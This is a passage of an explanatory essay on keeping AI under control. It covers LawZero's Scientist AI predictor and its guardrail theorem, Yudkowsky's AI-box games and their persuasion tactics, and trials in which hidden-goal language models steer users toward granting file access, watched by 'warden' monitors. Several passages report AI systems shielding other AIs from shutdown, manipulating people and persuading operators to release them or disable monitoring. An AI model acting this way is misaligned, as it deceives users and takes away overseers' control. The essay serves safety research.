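They trace unwanted goals to two features of current training. Imitating human text can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that people approve of teaches it to choose answers by their effects. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He suspects the models learned this by imitating people, since it isn't clear how protecting other AIs would help a model earn rewards. His explanation is plausible, but those experiments don't establish it.

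### From a newspaper report to a forecast

Suppose the health official asks Scientist AI about the antibiotic. Its core, the Predictor, only handles statements that are either true or false, so the question becomes "There will be a national shortage of the antibiotic in February." The Predictor answers with the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer is 0.05.

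Software first sorts every source in the training data into one of two kinds of record, a step that LawZero calls epistemic contextualisation. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a claim that somebody made. If a trade newspaper reported in October that a factory had stopped making the antibiotic, the software would record that the newspaper printed this claim on that date, but not whether the claim was true.

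An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author might, whether the author is informing, flattering or threatening the reader. The Predictor instead learns to explain why somebody wrote the text. Bengio gives the example of people claiming that the Earth is flat. No matter how many people repeat the claim, a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth does.

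Training moves Q(y | x), the Predictor's probability for a statement y in a context x, towards an ideal value, P(y | x). The ideal is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of possible explanations, favouring simpler ones, and updating on every record. Nobody can calculate it exactly. LawZero calls the Predictor honest if it aims at this value regardless of what its answers will cause, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

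The Predictor can answer directly or draw on the Explainer, another trained component that proposes intermediate statements. Here the Explainer might propose "The factory has stopped production." Suppose the Predictor assigns this a 60% probability, and puts the chance of a shortage at 40% if the factory has stopped and 15% if it has not. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 30%. The system can average over several sets of such statements and show the official these statements as reasons for its forecast.

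Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim being true among the possible reasons someone made it. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts in subjects such as politics, where its data consist almost entirely of claims.

Before the official sees the forecast, program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, runs a guardrail check. It asks the Predictor for the probability of some harm, which the designers have specified, if the system releases the answer (h₁) and if it withholds it (h₀). The system withholds the answer if

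log(h₁/(1 − h₁)) − log(h₀/(1 − h₀)) ≥ α.

The left side is the increase in the log-odds of harm, and the designers choose the limit α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The user sees only "noprediction".

### Where claims end and facts begin

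The approach depends heavily on how sources are sorted, but LawZero has so far published only a list of requirements for that step, not an algorithm. Its examples also differ slightly on what counts as a fact and what counts as a claim. *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The technical paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims, yet gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact.

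Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could classify whole databases instead of individual statements, and that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. That seems right for scattered errors, but an entirely fraudulent database of measurements would be more worrying, because the Predictor would treat every entry as fact.

Bengio also explained that the verified facts are mainly meant to teach the Predictor a form of language in which people can later ask what is true rather than what somebody would say. The Predictor will learn that form mostly from mathematics, programs and scientific data, and must then use it for questions about psychology or war. Bengio expects the system to give unconfident answers where this transfer fails.

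It could also fail less visibly. At the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio (2025) which part of the programme might be hardest. He answered that he could not completely rule out that the meanings of the unobserved statements would drift. "The factory has stopped production" might come to mean something closer to "informed people would say that the factory has stopped production". The Predictor would then give informed opinion as its estimate of the facts, possibly with great confidence. He proposed tests that compare the meanings with those an ordinary language model uses.

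### What consequence invariance rules out

Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of a model's answers on the world never influence how developers train or select it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this requirement to the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the rule for choosing among saved versions. None of the three may reward or penalise a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired.

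| Training method | Compatible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that human raters like | No | The rater's reaction is an effect of the answer |
| Rewarding published forecasts that come true | No | A forecast can help to make itself true |
| Keeping whichever saved version did best after release | No | Selection can favour steering just as a reward can |
| Fitting a fixed set of past records | Yes | The answers cannot change those records |
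| Teaching the model to forecast the effects of its answers | Yes, if the score depends only on matching the ideal probability | The model gains nothing by preferring one effect to another |

Bengio showed researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." His objection applies even to an oracle rewarded for accuracy. If the rewards cover all its future forecasts, the oracle could try to make the world more predictable, and it could also mislead people now to obtain more computing power. Bengio's claim that earlier researchers thought an oracle had to learn this way overlooks the counterfactual oracle.

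LawZero's objection to the first stage of training a language model, predicting existing text, is only that it teaches imitation.

The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For a predictor Q, let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. Training is consequence-invariant if Q and σQ always receive the same score, and if an update is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′. A process that favoured a predictor for bringing about one future over an equally probable alternative would fail this definition, because swapping the two futures would change which predictor it favoured.

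The paper illustrates the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling. If left and right are mirror images and a predictor with the symmetry announces a 60% chance of a step right at +3, it must announce 40% at −3. It therefore cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both positions, because that would require announcing more than 50% at each. It could still steer the marker towards zero from both sides, since zero is its own mirror image. Symmetry also offers little protection where the two outcomes were not equally likely to begin with.

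The rule is also hard to follow outside the laboratory. Hudson's warning about selection applies here, because a company that keeps whichever predictor performed best in deployment has broken the rule, even if its training code follows it. Most firms would consider this ordinary quality control. LawZero also allows a later training run to include records of what happened after earlier answers. No single run then rewards steering, but successive models could still be subject to the feedback that Hardt analysed.

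### The safety theorem

Training might produce a dangerous predictor on its way to the ideal one. The 2026 theorem limits the probability of this.

The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system persuading its operators to disable monitoring, and decide how much the whole system may add to the log-odds of that event. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would exceed this limit, as judged by the ideal probabilities P. Let A be the set of dangerous predictors, and ν_t(A) the probability that training has produced one after t steps. The theorem is

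ν_t(A) ≤ C × R.

The definitions of R and C group predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal overall. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are randomly initialised. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

The proof uses two bounds that hold in every band: the initial fraction of dangerous predictors is at most R, and the fraction after t steps is at most C times the initial fraction. The fraction after t steps is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so also on average across the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 100%, which rules nothing out.

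The inequality is proved. So is the claim that the ideal probabilities are themselves consequence-invariant. The claim that C and R are small rests on informal argument, and nobody has measured either. LawZero's researchers offer three reasons to expect small values:

- A random network is very unlikely to contain a working plan for a difficult harm.
- Such a harm would require many errors that fit together, because the guardrail would have to miss the danger again and again.
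- Consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that would lead towards those errors.

Bengio illustrates the rarity with the game of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. But programs trained with rewards do learn to win at Go, so rarity is no protection when a training signal leads toward the rare outcome. Accurate predictors are also vanishingly rare among random networks, and the plan depends on training finding them. The argument therefore relies heavily on the third reason, and it works only if nothing that makes a predictor accurate also tends to make it dangerous.

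The chance of large-scale harm depends heavily on how a predictor's errors are related. Suppose the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence.

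Errors in neural networks often have common causes. A predictor that underestimated the harm of warm, flattering replies might approve all 10,000 because of that weakness. If one predictor in a hundred had it, the fraction of predictors approving them all would be 10⁻², not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. An appendix to the paper acknowledges the more general problem that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors they need barely affect the loss. LawZero would counter this by including many questions about harm in training, so that such errors raise the loss. That should help with harms the designers have thought of.

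Researchers could test the claim by collecting predictors with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is. Random networks with low losses are so rare that nobody could collect them by generating networks at random and checking their losses.

The theorem's standard for danger is based on what an ideal reasoner could infer from the data. If the data contain no sign that flattery harms vulnerable people, the ideal reasoner would miss the harm too, and the predictor would not count as dangerous by that standard.

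Another assumption is that the guardrail would make even an ideal predictor safe. This could be false, because small risks can add up. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance without the system, and each answer adds 0.05 to its log-odds, well below a limit of 0.5 per answer. If the effects accumulated, a hundred answers would add 5 and raise the chance to 60%. The authors suggest a total risk budget for the system but leave the details to future work.

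### Which self-fulfilling forecast it reports

Since the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, the scaffold has to decide what to release when publication changes the outcome. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" means that the Predictor treats the release as an action and works out its effects. This is the fixed-point condition, so in the antibiotic example the scaffold chooses 50%.

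The guardrail may then block the answer. The chance of a shortage is 30% if nobody hears a forecast and 50% if the 50% forecast is published, an increase of 0.85 in the log-odds. If the designers count a shortage as harm and set α at 0.5, the official gets no forecast. An official who knows the rule could infer from the silence that the forecast was alarming, and order extra stock anyway. The authors assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. Withholding a warning is often risky, because people could have used it to prevent the harm.

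When several forecasts would each come true if reported, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules. It might pick the one with the lowest predicted harm, so for the bank whose chance of a run could be 10%, 60% or 90%, it would report 10%. This is better than leaving the choice to a network's hidden preferences, because people can audit and dispute the rules. The system still influences the outcome, and whoever writes the rules gains that influence.

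Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a hypothetical election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it predicts will win does win. Trying to avoid harm gives little guidance in that case. A rule of always naming the incumbent would be easy to audit but would still decide elections. Withholding the forecast seems better, though the designers would have to classify swinging an election as harm.

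If every forecast would be wrong once released, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest error. For the officials who impose social distancing only when the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds 50%, that forecast is exactly 50%. They would then do nothing, and the wave would come. A forecast of 51% would be almost as accurate and would prevent the wave, so the scaffold needs to account for harm as well as accuracy.

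### Misuse and honest mistakes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as dependent on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The safety case covers only the danger that the Predictor develops goals of its own, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

A general planning a coup could therefore still use the Predictor's honest answers. The guardrail might block the general's questions, but only if its designers had listed coups as a harm and the general could not switch it off. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent accidental loss of control. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification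 and operational controls.

### Doubts about competitiveness and timing

Gwern argues that a system learns more when it can choose its own experiments. This counts against a predictor that only studies records, because records often show that two things occur together without showing which causes the other. Bengio's answer is to keep prediction from existing data separate from decisions about what data to collect next. The Predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, and people or a guarded agent can carry it out. Its data can also include other people's experiments, so it isn't limited to correlations, but it would depend on those people having run the right ones.

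Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a practical version of this worry. A year or two earlier, models that knew a great deal had struggled to use a web page and needed much more training to become useful. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next. That may work, but LawZero has not yet shown that it does.

Wiblin also doubted Bengio's belief that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because if it were, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that firms competing fiercely have little attention for a different approach. Both explanations are believable, but neither is evidence that Scientist AI would be more capable. LawZero makes a stronger claim, that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theorem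 doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover how accurate a Predictor would be for a given amount of money, or how often the guardrail would withhold useful answers.

Bengio accepted that a company using an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor its own model would need roughly twice as much computing, but he expects a specialised monitor to need less. A full agent would require about as much computing as today's leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford by itself.

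Time may be the harder constraint, because the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch and companies are already releasing capable agents every few weeks. Bengio proposes that LawZero start by fine-tuning an existing model into a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail would lack the guarantee but might still reduce risk and gain time. He argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies the attempt, and that work on current methods should continue alongside it.

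Bengio thinks that if a powerful agent trains against an imperfect guardrail, it will eventually find a mistake to exploit. The later design is meant to avoid this by training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. LawZero cannot do this with the early product because the agents belong to other companies. It can make the guardrail reject actions whenever it is unsure, but this helps only if the guardrail is unsure in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

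No results from a trained Predictor appear to have been published as of early December 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany.

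Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two experiments. In the first, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger model and measure whether deception falls as training continues, without a loss of ability. LawZero has already found a problem with the second experiment. Most of the openly available models it tried score lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because they had overfitted to the tests. A lower score therefore would not show that honesty had made a model less capable.

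## Role-playing games in which a person plays the boxed AI

In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to release it. The game is relevant to the strong reading of premise 3, that answers can lead people to do things they would reject if they reasoned properly. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told a sceptic on a mailing list that the game was meant to show people who were sure they could always refuse that they were wrong.

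The players meet in a private text channel and talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky published these rules:

- The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and has the authority to do so as well as the physical means.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but cannot offer real bribes or make real threats. The only real money is a small sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper refuses.
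- Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character.
- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

He wrote these rules up only after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he still followed the restrictions on the AI player in both games.

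### Yudkowsky's five games

In March 2002 Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper against Yudkowsky, who played the AI. Russell would collect $10 if he kept the AI in. In July David McFadzean played the same role for $20. Both let the AI out, and both confirmed it on a public mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote that the second game took about four hours, so McFadzean kept talking for about two hours after he could have stopped and claimed the money.

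Yudkowsky gives a different account of what seems to be the same bet in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. In that version, the gatekeeper would owe $20 for releasing the AI and win nothing for refusing, and paid the $20 after losing. The gatekeeper was $20 better off refusing in both versions, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about details that only Yudkowsky has reported.

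He later played three more games, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could convince them. He won the first, lost the next two and then gave up, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. These results come from his own essay, as quoted in *AI-box experiment*, an article on the sceptical site RationalWiki. He mentions an offer of $5,000 but doesn't give the dates of the games or the sums he played for.

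Two of the three gatekeepers have backed up Yudkowsky's account. The one who released him later wrote in a forum discussion that curiosity about his methods had mattered more than the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. Russell Wallace, who did not release him, wrote that he had taken the question seriously but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". Yudkowsky's other loss seems to be known mainly from his own account, though people rarely make up losses.

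Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large ones, but this is weak evidence that large stakes help gatekeepers resist. If the stakes made no difference, both small-stakes games would be among his three wins 30% of the time. The later gatekeepers also had a different attitude from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought they were mostly curious, and not sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them.

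### Other players' games

*Reflections on being an AI in a box* (Garret, 2008) describes a two-hour game in which Ron Garret, an amateur magician, played the AI and failed to persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. He approached the game as an improvised drama in which the gatekeeper has to want to believe. He gave his AI a name, a female personality and a detailed backstory, and looked for ways to arouse sympathy or fear. Despite losing, Garret came away convinced that a superhuman AI "would have no trouble" getting out and that he would eventually succeed himself if he tried again, so it is unclear what result would have changed his mind.

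In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous player Tuxedage reported two victories in September 2013, the first as the gatekeeper and the second as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage had lost as the AI that January and lost two more games soon after the victories. By the end of the year Tuxedage's own tally was three wins and three losses, which fits the reported games only if it leaves out the win as gatekeeper.

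When readers later asked whether releasing the AI had been the right decision, SoundLogic was unsure at first. After more thought, SoundLogic no longer endorsed the decision, and said the game had brought on a "let the AI out of the box phase" that lasted quite a while. This fits the strong reading of premise 3, in which a conversation influences a person to do something they reject on reflection.

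Yudkowsky may have won differently. After talking to him, Garret believed that Yudkowsky had simply argued that releasing the AI would do good and convinced his gatekeepers, although he didn't believe the argument himself. The argument would have been insincere, but gatekeepers who weighed and accepted it would still have been reasoning. That would be much less alarming than having their judgement bypassed.

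In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes having been certain of winning. Datawitch planned to break character if necessary, and to refuse even after conceding that the AI was right, both of which the rules allow. After about four hours, Datawitch was exhausted and let the AI out, and later reported that a second game would probably end sooner. However, the players had set no stake, and the opponent was a housemate who knew Datawitch well. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers never to play against friends, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments. Datawitch replied that an AI could learn just as much from old chat logs. That is plausible for an assistant with access to someone's messages, but less so for a boxed AI whose builders control what it reads.

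A gatekeeper can also do badly without releasing the AI. In one game, the gatekeeper behaved like a cautious government office, declaring some of the AI's proposals illegal and stopping to check others with colleagues. These delays used up much of the AI player's time, and the AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the records of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and had let it release nanobots into the atmosphere.

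Yudkowsky's rules deliberately exclude such victories. The AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or grants an internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. The game therefore tests only whether a person will knowingly open the box. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* similarly argues that if an operator called Alice builds things for the AI that she doesn't fully understand, she is already acting as its arms and legs, and the AI doesn't need to ask her to let it out.

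### Who plays and who reports the result

In his early games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing as a safety strategy and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. That was a sensible way to test their claim, but it reveals little about how often other people would give way. SoundLogic volunteered partly because being unable to imagine a persuasive argument felt like "a glaring hole in my knowledge". Someone who plays to find out what could change their mind is likely to listen more openly than a real guard would.

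*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023) argues that AI safety researchers are the wrong people to guard a boxed AI, because they have spent years thinking about strange scenarios and pride themselves on changing their minds when they hear a good argument. It argues instead for guards with simple, firm principles, such as spies or prison officers. It also suggests that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, would be unlikely to talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours.

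One reader answered that prisoners have little to offer and that a guard who frees one will almost certainly suffer for it. Another replied that someone who released a dangerous AI might also face arrest, but that in the game the AI player invents the backstory and can say there will be no punishment. Both replies have some force, because a superhuman AI could offer far more than any prisoner, and the game removes a deterrent that a real operator would feel. An AI company also might not hire guards who dislike new arguments, since its operators need to understand the answers well enough to use them.

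The essay estimates that the AI player wins about half the time, but nobody knows how many games people have played. Gatekeepers' wins may be underreported, because a gatekeeper who wins easily has little to write about. Two readers of Datawitch's account said they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether such results usually go unreported. Tuxedage knew of many games the AI had lost, and of only one AI player besides Yudkowsky and Tuxedage who had won. Tuxedage also wrote that a gatekeeper should win by default and called the exceptions "a statistical anomaly".

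Another of Datawitch's readers offered to stake between $10,000 and $100,000 as gatekeeper, at odds of ten to one in the AI player's favour, so the AI player would have to risk at least $1,000. Anyone with better than about a one in eleven chance of getting out would have expected to profit, but nobody in the discussion accepted. This suggests that few potential AI players are that confident in their powers of persuasion, though it doesn't prove that the game is unwinnable against a determined opponent, because few people can comfortably risk even $1,000.

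Secrecy makes the reported wins hard to interpret. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote, again under the title *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that people who read a transcript would say its argument wouldn't have convinced them, and would miss that a different one might have. He has a point, because a good AI player adapts the argument to the gatekeeper. Datawitch adds that both players would have behaved differently if they had expected to publish the conversation.

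But without a transcript, an outsider cannot tell whether the gatekeeper gave in to a good argument, to relentless pressure, or for a reason that has nothing to do with boxed AIs. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might agree to lose so that the public will take the danger seriously. The RationalWiki article lists appealing to this motive as a tactic for the AI player, and notes that it works even on a gatekeeper who has dropped out of character. Yudkowsky told his sceptical correspondent that the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that obtaining consent would itself show something. It would show something about that gatekeeper, but an operator guarding a real, dangerous AI would have no reason to release it as a warning to the public.

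A reader of Datawitch's account suggested a compromise in which a trusted person would read the log and report only whether the AI player had offered a real bribe, or whether the gatekeeper had given way to publicise AI risk. Something similar happened in Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, when a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This check makes cheating unlikely in that game, but doesn't show what persuaded SoundLogic.

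Hal Finney, a participant in the 2002 discussion, proposed a check that would leave the game's conversation private. Before the game, other people would question the gatekeeper in public and supply reasons for keeping the AI in the box, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

### What the rules make easier and harder

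The AI player has some handicaps. A person plays the AI, usually for a couple of hours, and Tuxedage had to prepare a script because there was no time to think during the game. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here is one", and both must pretend that it works. The gatekeeper isn't tempted by a real cure and doesn't feel guilty about leaving a real patient to die. A boxed AI that had already produced several working drugs would have far more to bargain with.

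For the same reason, nothing terrible happens when the gatekeeper gives in, and Datawitch's critics pointed out that a person who types "you are out" knows this. Datawitch accepted that the stakes were lower, but answered that the gatekeeper's task was also easier, because a real operator might have to resist for eight hours a day. It's unclear which difference matters more, and games between people cannot settle the question.

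Some of the rules put more pressure on the gatekeeper than a competent project would allow. The AI player supplies the result of every test, so if the gatekeeper asks scientists to check the AI's reasoning, the AI player can report that they found no flaws. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed, and the conversation continues at once. The gatekeeper may not consult friends during the game, but may quote imaginary advice from them.

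The gatekeeper also has to stay in the conversation. One reader noted that an AI player could make it so unpleasant that the gatekeeper would rather lose than endure the rest. Tuxedage's version of the rules goes further than Yudkowsky's by forbidding gatekeepers to do anything else during the game, or to answer every message with "k" without reading it. These restrictions make the game more realistic if a real operator would have to read and understand the AI's answers, but they remove two of the simplest defences.

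A real project could stop a conversation as soon as the AI mentioned its own release. It could have the operator discuss each argument with colleagues who had never spoken to the AI. It could also test a proposed drug before considering any further request, and delay every change to the box by a month. Different people could read the answers and control the box. If the health ministry's machine asked for a live feed of pharmacy orders, the official could pass the request to an engineer, who would assess it without seeing the rest of the conversation.

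A panel could also help, depending on how it makes decisions. Suppose each of five people would agree to release the AI 60% of the time, independently of the others. The AI would be released about 8% of the time if all five had to agree, but about 99% of the time if any one of them could release it. Requiring all five to agree protects less if the same argument works on everyone or if panel members persuade each other.

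Yudkowsky suggested several variants of the game, including one in which a committee must agree to release the AI and one in which the AI can talk to each member secretly. In another, the AI also wins if it tricks the gatekeeper into accepting a harmful gift, and an outside judge decides whether it has done so. He had no time to run these variants himself. All the games described here had a single gatekeeper.

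Yudkowsky rightly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but a few cases are enough to show that an operator's confidence is a poor safeguard by itself. Datawitch and McFadzean were both sure they would refuse to release the AI, and both gave way to a human player. The games provide much less support for Yudkowsky's broader claim that a superhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal. He lost to at least one gatekeeper who never came close to releasing him, and a project with delays and outside advisers would be harder to persuade than any of these players.

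Current language models could play the prisoner instead of a person, which would allow researchers to run hundreds of games with randomly chosen gatekeepers. No published version appears to have a language model play the prisoner while people decide whether to release it. The nearest equivalent is a controlled trial in which a model asks its users for access to their files.

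## Controlled trials of how far AI conversation moves people

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave a language model hidden goals and had it talk to 120 paid volunteers about four decisions, one of which resembles a boxed AI's request for more access:

- A coding assistant helps the participant set up a website and discusses which files it may use. Its hidden goal is permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, the folder that holds their personal files.
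- A consultant helps the participant choose between two job candidates. Its hidden goal is to get the weaker one hired.
- An adviser helps the participant pick a strategy to present to a company's board. Its hidden goal is the bolder strategy, although the figures suggest that it might pay less.
- A broker helps the participant choose among three funds. Its hidden goal is a fund that pays the broker a high fee and is not the best investment.

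Every participant made all four decisions, each after a conversation of about ten turns. In two of the four, picked at random, the model had no hidden goal and just helped. In the other two it had one, and the decisions of participants who had no warning matched that goal 65.4% of the time.

The participants could see the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds, so they had reason to reject the choice the model was steering them toward. The trial therefore bears on the strong reading of premise 3, that answers can lead people to do things they would reject if they reasoned properly. But the 65.4% figure overstates the model's influence, because it includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the two candidates would hire the weaker one half the time. Wachowiak and colleagues had no group that decided without an AI, so their best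 evidence comes from comparing people who faced the model alone with people who had help.

### A second model that warns the user

The help came from a "warden", another language model that read the conversation as it happened. After each message from the first model, the warden either sent the participant a private warning or stayed silent. It could not see the first model's private reasoning or block its messages, and participants could ignore the warnings. With a warden present, the first model succeeded only 30.4% of the time. Its success rate fell by 39 percentage points for file access, 45 for the investment and 38 for the board strategy. The 19-point fall for hiring could be due to chance, since each comparison had only about 30 decisions per side.

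The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it watched, which is encouraging because anything that watches a very capable oracle will probably be weaker than the oracle. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models played the users. The model with a hidden goal succeeded in 34.7% of them without a warden, in 13.5% with a weak warden, and in 10.8% with a warden as capable as itself. The simulations are weak evidence about people, since no single simulated user predicted the volunteers' decisions well. Also, no one had trained the model with the hidden goal to get past a warden, and Bengio expects powerful agents to learn to defeat imperfect guardrails through such training.

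The warden's main drawback was false warnings. When the first model had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the sensible choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it made some cautious people more cautious. The harm was less clear in the file access task, where participants who turned down a justified request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading only the files the assistant needed, as a careful operator might.

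Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. The warden prevented about 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoiled about 9 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden is worthwhile only if more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If the true rate is one in a hundred, then over 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. That would be hard to justify for a public chatbot, but it might be worthwhile for an operator who could release a dangerous AI, because that one mistake could outweigh thousands of needless refusals. The operator would still have to take the warnings seriously after hundreds of false ones.

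### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Other trials compare how far AIs and skilled human persuaders can shift opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

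The AI moved people about 14 points further than the neutral chat did. World-championship debaters managed about 8 points and professional canvassers about 7, although both had time to prepare and could win large cash bonuses. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on trials with nearly 100,000 people, Gausen (2025) reported a similar range of 12 to 16 percentage points for the leading models.

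Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages until it wrote at about the debaters' pace.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
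| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Because they imposed these limits themselves, the result is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it writes and how fast. The result can't separate the effects of speed and length, because the slowed AI also wrote less.

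The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is a correlation, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it has several possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both would be compatible with rational persuasion. But people might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, and an AI that relied on this would be exploiting a bias.

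Some of the evidence points to that less flattering explanation. The total number of claims, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up.

The results with the slowed AI suggest an easy precaution for operators. Limiting the length and speed of an oracle's answers would take away its advantage over a skilled human, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised against long, undirected conversation with an oracle. But the slowed AI still moved opinions by roughly 10 points, and skilled humans playing the AI-box game have talked gatekeepers into opening the box. Shorter answers also give the operator less information, which is the reason for consulting an oracle.

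In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence over the neutral chat. The AI, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21 pence. The result shows that the AI can influence what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is a very small sacrifice.

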